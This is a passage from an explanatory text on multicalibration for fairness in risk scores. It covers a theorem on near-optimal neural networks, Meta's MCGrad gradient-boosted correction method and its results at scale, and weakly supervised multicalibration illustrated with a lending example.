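The proof uses the same kind of correction as the original algorithm. If a small network can detect a gap larger than the bound, adding its output to the score reduces the squared loss by more than α + ε. The corrected score is also a network, with only about k more nodes. So either the original network was not close to the best for its size, or slightly larger networks are better by more than α. The second case is rare because the lowest loss is between 0 and 1 and never rises as networks get larger, so it can drop by α only a limited number of times.

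Unlike the earlier theorem by Liu and colleagues, this one does not require scores close to the true probabilities. But with k = 100 and α = 0.0001, a network with the lowest possible loss has a bound of 0.01, which still allows an average gap of 0.2 in a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. The theorem also allows up to about a million exceptional network sizes, although a small penalty on size during training avoids them.

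The most important assumption is that the loss on the whole population is nearly as low as possible, which rules out networks that have memorized their training data. The theorem also does not show that standard training algorithms find the best network. Błasiok and colleagues warn against concluding that fairness "comes for free" from training neural networks.

### MCGrad: multicalibration at Meta

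*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why companies have rarely used multicalibration: someone has to define the groups, the algorithms are slow on large datasets, and they can make a model worse. The paper's algorithm, developed mostly at Meta, needs only a list of features, such as age and country.

MCGrad trains gradient-boosted trees to correct the existing score. The trees take the listed features and the score as inputs, so a branch can isolate a group such as adults in one country with scores between 0.2 and 0.3. The algorithm adds the trees' output to the log-odds of the score. Since this changes the scores, it then trains new trees on the corrected scores and repeats the process.

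Two safeguards limit overfitting. The algorithm stops when another round would increase the loss on separate validation data, and if even the first round would do that, it keeps the original scores. It also requires more people before it corrects extreme scores. A person with score s counts as s(1 − s) towards a minimum total, so a correction at a score of 0.01 needs about 25 times as many people as one at 0.5. Without this requirement, a tree could group together a few hundred people with low scores and no positive outcomes, and the algorithm could wrongly set their scores to almost zero.

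Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models, which together make more than a million predictions per second. In live tests on one platform, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling for 24 of 27 models. On another platform, which has more than 120 models, it improved cross-entropy for 89 per cent of them, expected calibration error for 86 per cent and a measure of ranking for 77 per cent.

These results show that multicalibration can work at a very large scale and improve predictions. They are less informative about fairness, because the figures all measure overall performance, not errors in particular groups. Platt scaling is also a weak baseline here, since it uses only the score, while MCGrad can use the features to learn patterns the original model missed.

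### When outcomes are missing

Even if the fairness step needs no outcomes, multicalibrating the score does. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to do it with incomplete information. In one of their settings, the lender has a sample of people who repaid, a sample of people with unknown outcomes, and an estimate π of the overall repayment rate. For a subpopulation U at score s, the average error of the score, multiplied by the share of the population it applies to, is

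π × (share of repayers who are in U with score s) − s × (share of everyone who is in U with score s).

In the example population, π is 880/2,000 = 0.44. Women in A with a score of 0.5 are 70 of the 880 repayers and 100 of the 2,000 applicants, so the formula gives 0.44 × 0.0795 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.01. Dividing by their 5 per cent share of the population gives the correct gap of 0.2, even though the lender never used a record of a default. The result depends on a good estimate of π. If the lender used 0.40 instead of 0.44, the measured gap would be 0.14.

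Similar formulas work for two samples without outcomes, if the samples' repayment rates are known and different, and for a sample of positive cases with a probability for each person. Futami and Ishida use these estimates in an algorithm that finds and corrects gaps. In their experiments, estimates from incomplete data could track those from full outcome data. Models trained on incomplete data were often less well calibrated, but incomplete data could improve the calibration of models trained on full outcomes.

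The formula assumes that the known repayers are a random sample of everyone who would repay. A lender's own records, which cover only approved applicants, rarely meet this condition. If the lender has always rejected women in A with a score of 0.5, none of them appear among its known repayers. The formula would then give a gap of −0.5 and cut their score to zero, even though 70 per cent of them would repay.
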